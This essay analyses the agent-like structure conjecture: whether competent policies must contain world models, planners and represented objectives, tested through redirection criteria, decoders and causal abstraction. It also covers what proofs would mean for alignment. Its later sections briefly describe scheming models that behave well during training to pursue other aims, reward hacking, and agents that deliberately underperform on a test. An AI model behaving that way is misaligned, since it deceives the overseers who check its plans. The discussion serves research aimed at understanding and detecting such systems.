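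These methods find an objective that explains an agent's behaviour, but they don't show whether the agent stores that objective. They would infer the same reward for a robot with a separate precomputed policy for each test building as for one that stored the reward and planned. If the inferred reward also predicts what the robot does in buildings its designers could not have foreseen, that is evidence, though not proof, of a stored objective, because precomputed policies become a less plausible explanation.

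### Theorems that take the goal as an input

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about goal-conditioned policies, so it assumes that a policy takes goals as input and can't prove that it must. It shows how to recover the environment from a policy and its goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal from a policy and its environment. The tester must already know the goal, because the robot's choice between "at most two successes" and "more than two" is informative about a door only if the tester knows that these were the alternatives.

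Theorems about memory don't show that a competent policy must represent its objective. In Yamin and colleagues' setting, the policy receives its goal at every step along with the contents of its memory, so the memory doesn't need to store the goal. Nayebi derives predictive structure from low average regret, but a prediction doesn't specify which outcome to aim for.

The usual way of measuring performance doesn't assume a stored objective either. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function as external to the agent and as a statement of the designer's problem. It notes that an explicit representation of the function inside the agent is "by no means required".

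### Whether the goal belongs to the world model

Wentworth suggests in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* that the goal passed to the search process probably contains pointers to variables in the world model. For example, a delivery robot's goal might be for the variable for a parcel's location to equal the variable for the addressee's location. If the addressee moves to another office, the robot updates its model, and the same goal directs it to the new office. A goal written in terms of camera images would need a new description for every office.

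In the comments, Q Home asked why the goal has to be outside the world model when it could be an extra object within it. For example, the robot's floor plan might contain a flag that marks the destination. Q Home also suggested that if a person's goals were completely entangled with the rest of the brain, a minor conflict between its parts might grow until it overwrote the whole personality. This is a reason to think that keeping goals separate could be useful, but not that every competent system must do so.

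The flag is a fair objection to any definition that requires the goal to be outside the model. It matters less if the definition requires only that the goal can be changed independently, because moving the flag redirects the robot without changing its information about walls and doors. A harder case is a robot whose model predicts that it will reach the mail room, and which acts to make its predictions come true. Its goal is one of its predictions, so changing the goal means changing what the model predicts.

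### What a theorem would have to show

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot take a vase to a different place, but no comparable change makes a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells.

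This suggests a redirection criterion for a represented objective. Suppose a system has a part with several possible settings $g$, and that $\pi_g$ is its policy when the part has setting $g$ and everything else is unchanged. Each setting corresponds to an objective $U_g$. For an environment class $M$ and a small allowed regret $\epsilon$, the criterion requires that

$$\sup_{\mu \in M} \left[ V_\mu^*(U_g) - V_\mu^{\pi_g}(U_g) \right] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } g.$$

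Changing the part must therefore redirect the system's behaviour while preserving its competence. Three further conditions keep the criterion from being trivial:

- The objectives must be fixed in advance, or an observer could attribute a suitable one to whatever behaviour each setting produced.
- No single policy may satisfy the inequality for every objective, or a part that did nothing would pass.
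- The part must be small, because replacing a robot's entire program can give it any goal. Six bits are enough to specify one of 50 rooms.

The thermostat with a dial meets the criterion for a range of temperatures. The mechanical thermostat is a borderline case, since a technician could reshape its strips for a new target. A robot that stores its current destination and which door to take next for every pair of rooms meets the criterion within its own building, even though it never plans. A robot that stores only the doors that lead to the mail room fails, because a new destination could require changes throughout the list. The criterion therefore tests for a represented objective without testing for search.

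The answer also depends on the choice of objectives $U_g$. Abel and Ho describe a result that some goals can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest experience. Suppose a patrolling robot must turn the same way at two junctions, either left or right, and its turns don't affect where it goes next. If each turn has its own reward, the combined total for left-left and right-right equals the combined total for left-right and right-left, so the two acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. A theorem that every competent system stores such rewards would be false for this robot, which could instead store the rule that its turns must match.

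Competence does require some storage if the robot receives its instruction only once. Suppose it later has to turn left for one destination and right for another, and nothing it observes in the meantime depends on the destination. To reach each destination more than half the time, it must remember something that depends on the instruction, for the same reason that it must remember which of two identical-looking buildings it is in.

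A robot told to go somewhere may need to remember only "turn left". But if doors may lock after it sets off, its memory must distinguish any two destinations that might later require different moves. Replacing its memory with the one a different instruction would have produced would then redirect the robot without making it less competent. This falls short of the full criterion because it replaces the whole memory, including any map, and the argument doesn't show that the goal occupies a small part of it.

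*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the search for internal goals, arguing that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from interaction with the environment. That is a good reason not to assume a stored objective, but the redirection criterion does not assume one. Once the objectives and the size of the part are fixed, an experiment can show whether a proposed part meets the criterion.

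A theorem that competence requires a represented objective is hardest to prove for a system with one built-in objective, because such a system never has to distinguish one goal from another. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) examines simulated creatures that evolved to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. They achieved perfect fitness with at most eight elements, of which only two hidden elements and two motors could store information beyond the current input. The article asks whether those four bits could be enough to represent the goal. One bit could specify which size to catch if the rest of the mechanism used it that way, so the small capacity doesn't rule out a represented goal. But the creatures can perform their single task perfectly without a setting that could redirect them to another.

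## When a system counts as containing a model or planner

The agent-like structure conjecture is a claim about a system's parts, so a proof must define when a system contains a part such as a world model or planner. Without a definition, two researchers can agree on every detail of how a system works and still disagree about whether it contains a world model. The presence of a model is easy to establish for a robot that keeps a floor plan in a labelled file, but much harder when modelling and planning are steps in a single loop, or when a neural network spreads each piece of information over thousands of numbers.

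### An agent that never stores its overall model

Flint's algorithm for mixing modelling with planning, from the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, is a loop of this kind. It reaches a sensible plan without storing an overall model. Suppose the delivery robot has to decide how many minutes $x$ to allow for a trip. In its three candidate world models, the corridor is clear, busy or blocked, and the trip takes 4, 6 or 14 minutes respectively. Given the sensor log, the models should have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalty is half the square of the error in $x$.

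An agent with separate parts would store these weights, calculate the average predicted time of 5.8 minutes and allow that long. Flint's algorithm starts with an arbitrary plan, such as 10 minutes. In each round it scores the models it has sampled (here, all three) and moves the plan slightly toward each one's predicted time, giving more weight to models with higher scores. With a step size of 0.1, one round changes the plan by

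$$0.1\,[\,0.5(4-x) + 0.4(6-x) + 0.1(14-x)\,] = 0.1\,(5.8 - x).$$

The plan goes from 10 to 9.58 minutes in the first round and reaches 5.82 after 50 rounds. The robot can discard the scores after every round, and they can't be recovered from the final plan, since weights of 0.82 on "clear" and 0.18 on "blocked" would also lead to 5.8 minutes. Flint says someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell modelling from planning.

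Q Home doubted that this avoids separate modelling, and also asked whether the memory holds a pointer to the best models even if it holds no model. Nobody in the thread answered, but the answer probably depends on how the algorithm samples models. If it samples blindly, it needs no pointer, but most of its samples are useless. For example, if one model in a million fits the evidence and each round samples 100, a good model turns up about once in 10,000 rounds. If the algorithm instead learns to favour models that have fitted well, it stores information about which models are good, which is most of what a world model is.

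Flint also argued that the best agents can't all be separated, because every separated agent has an equally good counterpart that isn't. This is true only if the amount of computation doesn't matter. Suppose there are 100 candidate models, 3,600 observations and 1,000 rounds of planning. Scoring a model means checking it against every observation. The mixed algorithm makes 360 million checks. An agent that scores each model once and keeps the results makes 360,000 checks, followed by 100,000 short planning steps. It can also reuse the scores when it receives a new goal.

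Flint's challenge was to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. The comparison makes this look promising but doesn't prove it, because it covers only two programs. A third program might keep the same scores and still mix modelling and planning in another way.

### A boundary around the part

Wentworth requires a search process or world model to be nearly isolated behind a suitable interface. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

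$$I(\text{inside}; \text{outside} \mid \text{interface}) \approx 0.$$

Read literally, this criterion excludes the planning robot it was meant to describe. Wentworth's interface for a search process consists of the goal and the plan, but the search process also has to query the world model. Suppose the west door is locked half the time, and the search process checks whether it is locked before choosing a shorter route through the east door. The plan is the same either way, but the search process has received one bit of information about the west door that neither the goal nor the plan contains.

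Adding the queries and answers to the interface solves this, but with a wide enough interface, almost any part meets the criterion. The internal states of a deterministic part depend only on its starting state and its inputs. If the starting state is fixed and the interface includes every input, the mutual information is zero, whether the part is a planner or the circuit that drives a wheel. So the criterion depends almost entirely on which interfaces count as suitable.

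Flint's algorithm fails this test because no part of it takes in observations and answers questions about the world. Whether that verdict is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer can't look up the robot's predicted travel time in the mixed algorithm, but can rely on it as much as on the separated one to respond sensibly to new evidence, provided the mixed algorithm has enough time.

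### A decoder that reads the model out

Neural networks rarely have parts with obvious boundaries, so researchers often train a second, simpler function to read information from a network's internal state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this practice into a definition. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network observes and $f_1$ the first part of its computation. The network contains a world model $\varphi$ if some simple decoder $g$ satisfies

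$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In the main example, $w$ is a real living room containing a robot vacuum cleaner, and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, which are left for later work.

Li and colleagues point out that the equation alone is too permissive. The observations may already contain the model. Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the full state of a system with $n$ variables, so seven readings may be enough for a system with three. Finding that state inside a network then shows only that the network preserved it. Li and colleagues therefore require that no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result, and that no simple function of the output does either, since a network trained to report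 the robot's position has to represent it.

A network could also compute a map that the rest of its computation does not use. In a network with thousands of dimensions, even a linear decoder can pick out some feature of the world that plays no part in the output. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related point that a linear decoder would also be expected to succeed on a generic high-dimensional transformation of the input in which the feature accounts for little of the variation.

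A linear decoder can also miss information that a network does use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's size, which is not a linear code.

For Flint's algorithm, the result depends on how long the decoder can observe the memory. A single snapshot contains the current plan and a few sampled models. A decoder that recorded the samples and their scores over many rounds could reconstruct all the weights. Q Home asked in a separate comment whether the parts of an agent have to be separate in space rather than in time. In this algorithm, the overall model is spread across many rounds and is never in memory all at once.

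### Changing a variable and checking the effect

A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Li and colleagues test for use by changing the information and observing the effect on the output. They discuss an earlier experiment in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron whose activity tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network write negative text, and fixing it at another made it write positive text.

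Causal abstraction generalises this test to whole algorithms. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both don't. A natural algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair does, then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and inserts the internal state that supposedly holds $B_1$ from one run into the other. The network's answer should change exactly when the algorithm's answer would change under the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer.

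If each variable must have its own set of neurons, the test can reject a network that does use the algorithm. Researchers who trained a network on this task found no such sets, but the algorithm fit after they rotated the space of neuron activities so that the variables matched weighted combinations of neurons.

Allowing translations of this kind creates the opposite error. One example is a circuit with two internal wires. The first, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches and has no effect on anything. The second, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No wire computes whether the second pair matches. But if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as "$D_1$ equals $D_2$", the circuit translates into the step-by-step algorithm. To change $B_1$ in this translation, the researcher has to replace the function that $D_2$ computes, which is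 far more drastic than changing a value. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say such a circuit implements the algorithm.

Flint's robot qualifies more easily under the causal test than under the boundary. If a tester changes the scoring so that the "blocked" model gets all the weight in every round, the plan moves toward 14 minutes, as it would if the robot came to believe the corridor was blocked.

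### Why flexible translations make the claim trivial

Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks. Early accounts of computation required only that the states of a physical system correspond to the states of a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such a correspondence can nearly always be found. For example, a cup of tea has a slightly different temperature in each second of an hour, so one can label each temperature with whatever state the delivery robot was in at that second. The tea then "runs" the robot's program. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to stand in the same causal relations as the program's. The tea fails this requirement because it would have cooled in the same way if the parcel had been somewhere else, whereas the robot would have taken another route.

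Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the causal requirement isn't enough if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states in every layer.
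- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

This is roughly because each internal state identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted translation can recover that input, compute what the algorithm would do after an intervention, and choose an internal state that makes the network give that answer. The translation therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network supplies little more than a list of states and their outputs.

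In experiments, trained translations came close to this. In one task, Sutter and colleagues tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In a small network for the matching-pairs task, accuracy still exceeded 80 per cent with random weights.

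However, these translations had learned something narrower than the algorithm, since their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial in judging a translation. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

### Limits on the decoder

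The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. In the sentence-completion task, an eight-layer translation fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began, so a good fit showed nothing about what the model had learned. A linear translation fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This gives some support for allowing only linear translations, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a formal reason for doing so, and a linear translation would miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly.

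Requiring the translation to be linear doesn't prevent false positives either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear translation can blend this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the blended variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are". The model therefore passes the causal test for a rule that women take plural verbs, although it follows no such rule.

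They prove that an invertible linear translation of this kind exists whenever one direction in a network separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They also found examples in real models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and an earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Using a slightly extended rotation, they found a variable that behaved as predicted. If its value in 27 + 64 is replaced with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, the model's answer should change from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the variable to add, even though the variable can control the answer. It is not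 proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

A limit on the decoder's description length keeps the decoder from supplying the model itself. If a building's floor plan takes 20,000 bits, a 25,000-bit decoder can contain the whole plan and output it even when applied to a doorstop. A 500-bit decoder that works for every building can't store the plans, so it must get each plan from the robot. But a short decoder could still build a world model from scratch by fitting one to the robot's raw sensor log. The limit must therefore cover computing time as well as length, or every robot that keeps a log will count as having a model.

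*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards. Each high-level variable should have its own set of low-level variables, tests should penalise translations that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once. According to the paper, these safeguards reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

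### Rice's theorem

Even a perfect definition might be impossible to apply. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program delivers parcels well. For any program $Q$, we can write a new program that runs $Q$ to the end, ignores the result and then steers the robot competently. The new program delivers parcels well if and only if $Q$ stops. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

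Rice's theorem seems to threaten the conjecture because of how Garrabrant framed the question in 2019. He asked for a class of agent-like architectures that could be defined equally well by what programs do or by how they are written. If an inspector could always recognise the architecture from the code, and exactly the programs with that architecture behaved like agents, then reading the code would always show whether a program behaves like an agent. The theorem rules this out. Garrabrant thought a probabilistic version that referred to a program's entire causal history might have a chance of working. A method of inspection that is wrong about a few rare programs doesn't contradict the theorem.

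The conflict also disappears if the implication goes only one way. The conjecture is that competent systems have agent-like structure, but a robot can have that structure and still be incompetent, for example if it has a planner and a badly wrong map. Recognising planners would then not be enough to decide which programs deliver parcels. Undecidability also doesn't make a claim false, since a statement can be true of every program even if no algorithm can classify the programs.

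Wentworth's reply that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs answers much of what remains of the objection from Rice's theorem. Altair's template, for instance, limits both the length of programs and the duration of runs, so there are finitely many programs, and one could in principle run them all if each step takes a bounded time. For finite automata, an algorithm can determine whether two machines always behave the same way. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also finds, contrary to earlier work, that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a given trait is decidable for arbitrary machines.

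*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* lists "Agent structure is formally undecidable" among the results that might be provable. One way to prove such a result starts from the requirement that a system use its parts. A program may include a complete planner in code that never runs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a section of code ever runs. An undecidability result would limit automatic tests for structure in unrestricted programs, but it would not show that competent programs lack planners.

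### Experiments on the evolution of modularity

Difficult cases would matter less if selection tended to produce clearly separate parts. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested a version of this idea in 2005 by evolving simulated logic circuits. *Evolution of Modularity* introduced their work to alignment researchers. It contrasts living things, whose parts often keep their function when biologists move them elsewhere, with the tangled designs that simulated evolution usually produces.

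The circuits had four inputs, and one pair of goals was

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (z \text{ XOR } w), \qquad G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (z \text{ XOR } w),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In each generation, the simulation made random changes to the circuits and kept those that came closest to the goal. With a constant goal, the evolved circuits were not modular. In the other condition the goal switched every 20 generations, and the circuits developed a separate module for each XOR. They also reached good solutions faster, although the target kept moving.

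The two goals give different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one gets only half the inputs right just after the goal switches. A modular circuit can recover by changing how it combines the two XOR results, while a non-modular circuit may need changes throughout. If the goal stays constant, a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007).

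Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, and derived a mechanism for the faster evolution. Later simulations show that the effect depends on how mutations change connection strengths. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections near zero. Gradient descent changes connection strengths by addition, so modular goals may not produce modular structure in networks trained that way.

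*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) found no increase in modularity in a model of gene networks with alternating targets, for any combination of parameters, even in a variant where only half of the target changed. The evidence from living organisms is also disputed. The 2007 work on bacteria linked more variable habitats to more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) could not confirm the link.

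Modularity can also evolve in ways that don't depend on changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes how it can evolve when a single set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) obtained modular networks by selecting for fewer or shorter connections as well as for performance. Their result is closer to Flint's challenge because the separation results from limited resources.

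None of these experiments involved planning, and their modules correspond to sub-goals rather than to a world model and a search process. A direct test of the conjecture would need to vary the building's layout and the robots' destination independently, then check whether the evolved robots kept information about the building separate from their current goal.

### Conditions for a measure of structure

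The cases above suggest several conditions that the undefined measure of structure in Altair's template should meet:

- It can give different scores to policies with the same behaviour, such as a planner and the table that an engineer compiled from it.
- Renaming variables, adding code that never runs or rotating a network's internal space does not change the score.
- The measure fixes the class of decoders in advance, uses the same decoder in every environment, and counts the decoder's length and computing time against the score.
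- Doorstops and untrained networks score close to zero.
- A part earns credit only if changing it has the predicted effect in new situations and removing it makes the system perform worse. The removal test has to allow for other parts taking over.
- A part can earn credit even if it is sometimes wrong. Geiger and colleagues adopt the view that a representation must carry information, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be mistaken. A robot whose map has one door in the wrong place still has a map.

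It is hard to decide which other changes should not affect the score. If no behaviour-preserving change affected it, the planner and the table would score the same, and the measure would depend only on behaviour. One option is to ignore a behaviour-preserving change only if it keeps memory and computing time within, say, a factor of ten of the original. Compiling a planner into a table would then usually count as a change of structure, because the table needs so much memory. So would converting the robot with 100 candidate models into Flint's mixed version, which makes 1,000 times as many checks. But if someone found a mixed algorithm that was as fast as the separated one, the measure would have to give both the same score, even though only one of them stores a model of the world.

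## What a proof or disproof would change for AI alignment

Altair hopes that proving or disproving the agent-like structure conjecture would make agents less confusing and so help people reduce existential risk from AI. Researchers have claimed several more specific benefits, some of which need much stronger theorems than others.

### Counting arguments about dangerous models

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous describe a kind of model, then estimate how common it is among all the models that would do well in training. One such kind is the mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, possibly not the one its developers intended. Another is the scheming model, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Altair thinks these counting arguments get at the core of the problem, but that someone eventually has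 to make them formal. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* adds that many machine-learning engineers do not accept the informal arguments, and that theorems could help different groups coordinate and give regulation more legitimacy.

A formal counting argument needs a probability distribution over models that resembles what training produces. It also needs information about objectives. Let $C$ mean that a model is competent, $A$ that it has agent-like structure and $D$ that it has a dangerous objective. Then

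$$P(A \text{ and } D \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\, P(D \mid A \text{ and } C).$$

The conjecture concerns only $P(A \mid C)$. Even if a theorem showed that this was 0.99, the probability of a dangerous agent could be anything from 0 to 0.99. The theorem would refute one reply to the counting arguments, that most competent models have no aims, but it would not show which aims training favours.

Cross met the same difficulty in later work on the conditions under which unlimited optimisation is catastrophic. Cross told a commenter that the result does not give a probability of catastrophe, because that would require a prior over the proxies (imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal) that training produces. Under some priors, catastrophe could be arbitrarily likely.

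### What to look for inside a network

Interpretability researchers usually work from the bottom up, examining a network's weights and activity to find out what it computes. A theorem about agent structure would let them work from the top down. Dovetail's *Defining agents* describes the aim as a criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. Researchers who found the agent's world model and values could read them, or give its planner a different goal.

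However, a proof that every competent network of a certain size contains a planner might not show where the planner is. Researchers could still have billions of parameters to search and no idea where to start.

A proof of the conjecture would change how researchers should interpret a failed search for a planner. Suppose a tool finds a planner 60 per cent of the time when there is one and never reports one that isn't there. If researchers first think there is a 50 per cent chance of a planner, a failed search should lower their estimate to about 29 per cent. If a theorem has made them 99 per cent sure there is one, the same result should lower their estimate only to about 97.5 per cent, and they should conclude that the tool probably missed it.

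A theorem can also describe what to look for inside an agent without specifying where it is. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret on a mixture of tasks must have persistent variables that track which regime it is in, and compares these variables to functional primitives of emotion. For example, if a delivery robot's building alternated between normal days and fire drills, researchers could look for activity inside the robot that changes when a drill starts and persists until it ends. Such variables are a more modest target than a planner, but they are specific enough to test for.

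### Choosing a definition of an agent

Dovetail expects a proof of the conjecture to be fairly strong evidence that the conjecture's definition of an agent is natural. Agent foundations has few other ways to choose between definitions. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods.

But a theorem supports a definition only if it also counts against the alternatives. Shannon's result, which Altair takes as a model, does this because entropy is the only measure that satisfies Shannon's axioms, apart from the choice of unit. The conjecture makes no similar uniqueness claim. A proof that every robust policy must contain a world model and a planner would also prove that every robust policy must contain a world model, so it would also support a definition that left out the planner. Similarly, Cross proved that certain robust policies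 contain loops, but nobody concludes from this that anything with loops is an agent.

To single out one definition of agent-like structure, researchers would have to show that every competent policy has the structure it describes, and find examples of competent policies that have no further structure. Each example would disprove a stronger version of the conjecture, so a convincing definition would probably come from a mixture of proofs and disproofs.

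### Recovering a model to check plans

Some safety proposals require a predictive model that supervisors can use to check an AI system's plans before it acts. Richens and colleagues point out that AI systems may become capable in environments that people don't know how to model. Under their theorem, supervisors could extract the model from the agent instead. The model's guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long sequences of goals, where they expect problems such as reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) to matter most.

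This benefit doesn't require a theorem about search or represented objectives. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the network's weights private. When a trained decoder is used to read out a model, the model may be partly in the decoder, and this procedure avoids that problem.

The number of questions a tester must ask is a serious obstacle. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and up to five possible results for each action, a tester needs about 3,000 questions, at six per transition. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so with the same number of actions and results, the tester needs about 160 billion questions. Asking them at 1,000 a second would take about five years. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. Such methods would presumably have to exploit regularities in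 the environment.

The procedure can also miss rare events, such as a lift breaking down on one journey in 1,000. A supervisor who relied on the recovered model might then consider a plan with 200 lift journeys perfectly safe, although it has an 18 per cent chance of at least one breakdown. To certify plans, a theorem would have to limit the error on dangerous transitions in particular.

It would also have to deal with agents that don't try their best. If an agent recognised the test and deliberately chose badly, its policy would violate the theorem's premise, and the recovered model could be wrong. The recovered dynamics also need not be what the agent uses to choose its plans.

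### What a disproof would offer

Altair regards a proof that a policy can perform robustly without being at all agent-structured, which would disprove the conjecture, as equally exciting. Dovetail argues that such policies would be less dangerous than agents, and that understanding them formally could give society the confidence to build them. They could also reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe, and so weaken the economic incentive to build dangerous systems.

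To build a useful system that doesn't plan, engineers would need more than an existence proof. The lookup table is already an example of competence without planning, but nobody can build one large enough to be useful. Even a disproof that met Wentworth's standard, by ruling out every plausible framework, might not describe a system anyone could train at a reasonable cost.

A more basic objection is that behaviour can be harmful whatever mechanism produces it. A pathogen can kill millions of people without a world model. If a non-agent steers the world towards a bad outcome as reliably as an agent would, it is just as dangerous, even without a planner.

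The best reply is that a policy's mechanism matters in situations nobody has tested. Suppose engineers block a corridor to stop a robot from delivering something dangerous. A robot with a stored route stops at the barrier, while a planner may find another way round. This is a good reason to care about structure, but it makes a disproof less reassuring, because the more kinds of interference a policy must overcome to count as robust, the fewer ways there are to stop it, whether or not it plans. A disproof about policies that are robust only in a limited class of environments would therefore be more reassuring than one about policies that can overcome almost any opposition. Non-agents might still be safer in other ways, for example if they were hard to redirect to a new goal.

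### From small environments to trained networks

Critics of agent foundations object that the field has not connected its idealised models to real systems. For instance, Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent can see its state, whereas a language model may work with websites and software whose states nobody could list.

Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* responds that theory can guide engineers without giving them exact numbers. For example, programmers avoid algorithms whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, without first calculating the time in seconds. Theory can also show that something is possible, as $E = mc^2$ did for extracting energy from matter, or that it is impractical, as chaos theory did for forecasting the weather a month ahead. Dovetail expects its own results to be mainly qualitative, such as showing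 that certain outcomes become exponentially unlikely under stated assumptions.

The comparison with running times only partly holds. An algorithm that takes cubic time on one ordinary computer takes cubic time on another, so the programmer can ignore the differences between the computers. Theorems about agents are more sensitive to their assumptions. For example, the guarantee for failure rates of one half or more no longer holds if policies can act at random. Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is encouraging because the conclusion still holds under a more realistic assumption. There are still few results of this kind, which are the best answer to the critics.

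### Agents that write down their plans

Many current AI agents combine a language model with ordinary software. The software stores the user's instruction, prompts the model for a plan, saves the plan as text and calls the model again for each step. Anyone with access to the files can read the objective and the plan, so a theorem that the whole system must contain them would add little. It may now be more useful to study what the language model itself contains.

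A theorem could still help because the written plan may not determine the agent's actions. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and a file lists the mail room as the parcel's destination. An engineer changes the destination to the kitchen. If the robot goes to the kitchen just as competently, the file is functioning as a represented objective. If it still goes to the mail room, something else is determining its destination, and the engineer has reason to look inside the model.

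To cover this case, a theorem would have to treat the language model as the policy and the files as part of its environment. That makes it harder to prove that the policy must contain anything, because a model that can write notes needs to remember less, just as a robot with chalk can mark the doors it has tried. The theorem would have to show what the model must contain even though it can write things down. None of the world-model theorems separates what the model must contain from what it can store in its environment.

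### The pace of the work

People who work on the conjecture describe slow progress. Altair's 2024 team of six spent a few hours a week on it and ran out of time to find a theorem. Later that year Altair started a fellowship, which by February 2025 had paid four people for about 1,000 hours of research, at a cost of about $24,000. He then reported that the group had published no papers, essentially because it had no results yet beyond small original ones in two of its posts. Participants had again spent most of the first three months learning the background. Altair also said he had produced no result of his own in three years of research.

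The group then received a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* offered ten-week positions but warned that results on these questions seem to take longer. Its suggested projects included finding a more plausible set of goals for the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and extending the Touchette-Lloyd bound to several time steps or to utility.

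Theorems in both directions followed in 2026. Cifuentes, who joined in November 2025, showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information a policy contains when it maximizes reward over many steps. Cross's theorem about automata came from the same fellowship. Nayebi, working separately at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a set of selection theorems in March and published them at a conference later in the year. The pace has increased, but most of these results are about world models or memory.

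Much of the delay comes before anyone can attempt a proof. The 2025 advertisement calls almost all of the group's ideas "pre-mathematical", because someone first has to translate them into a suitable formalism.

### AI systems that prove theorems

AI systems are now very good at the work that comes after that translation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of its Astra model solved ten open problems, using about $2,000 of computation to find the solutions. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from 4,000 problems, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic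 communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

AI models have probably made even modest tasks in agent foundations much cheaper. In early 2025, Altair looked into paying contractors to write the proofs of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle in Lean, but concluded that it would cost too much. A current model could probably write them cheaply.

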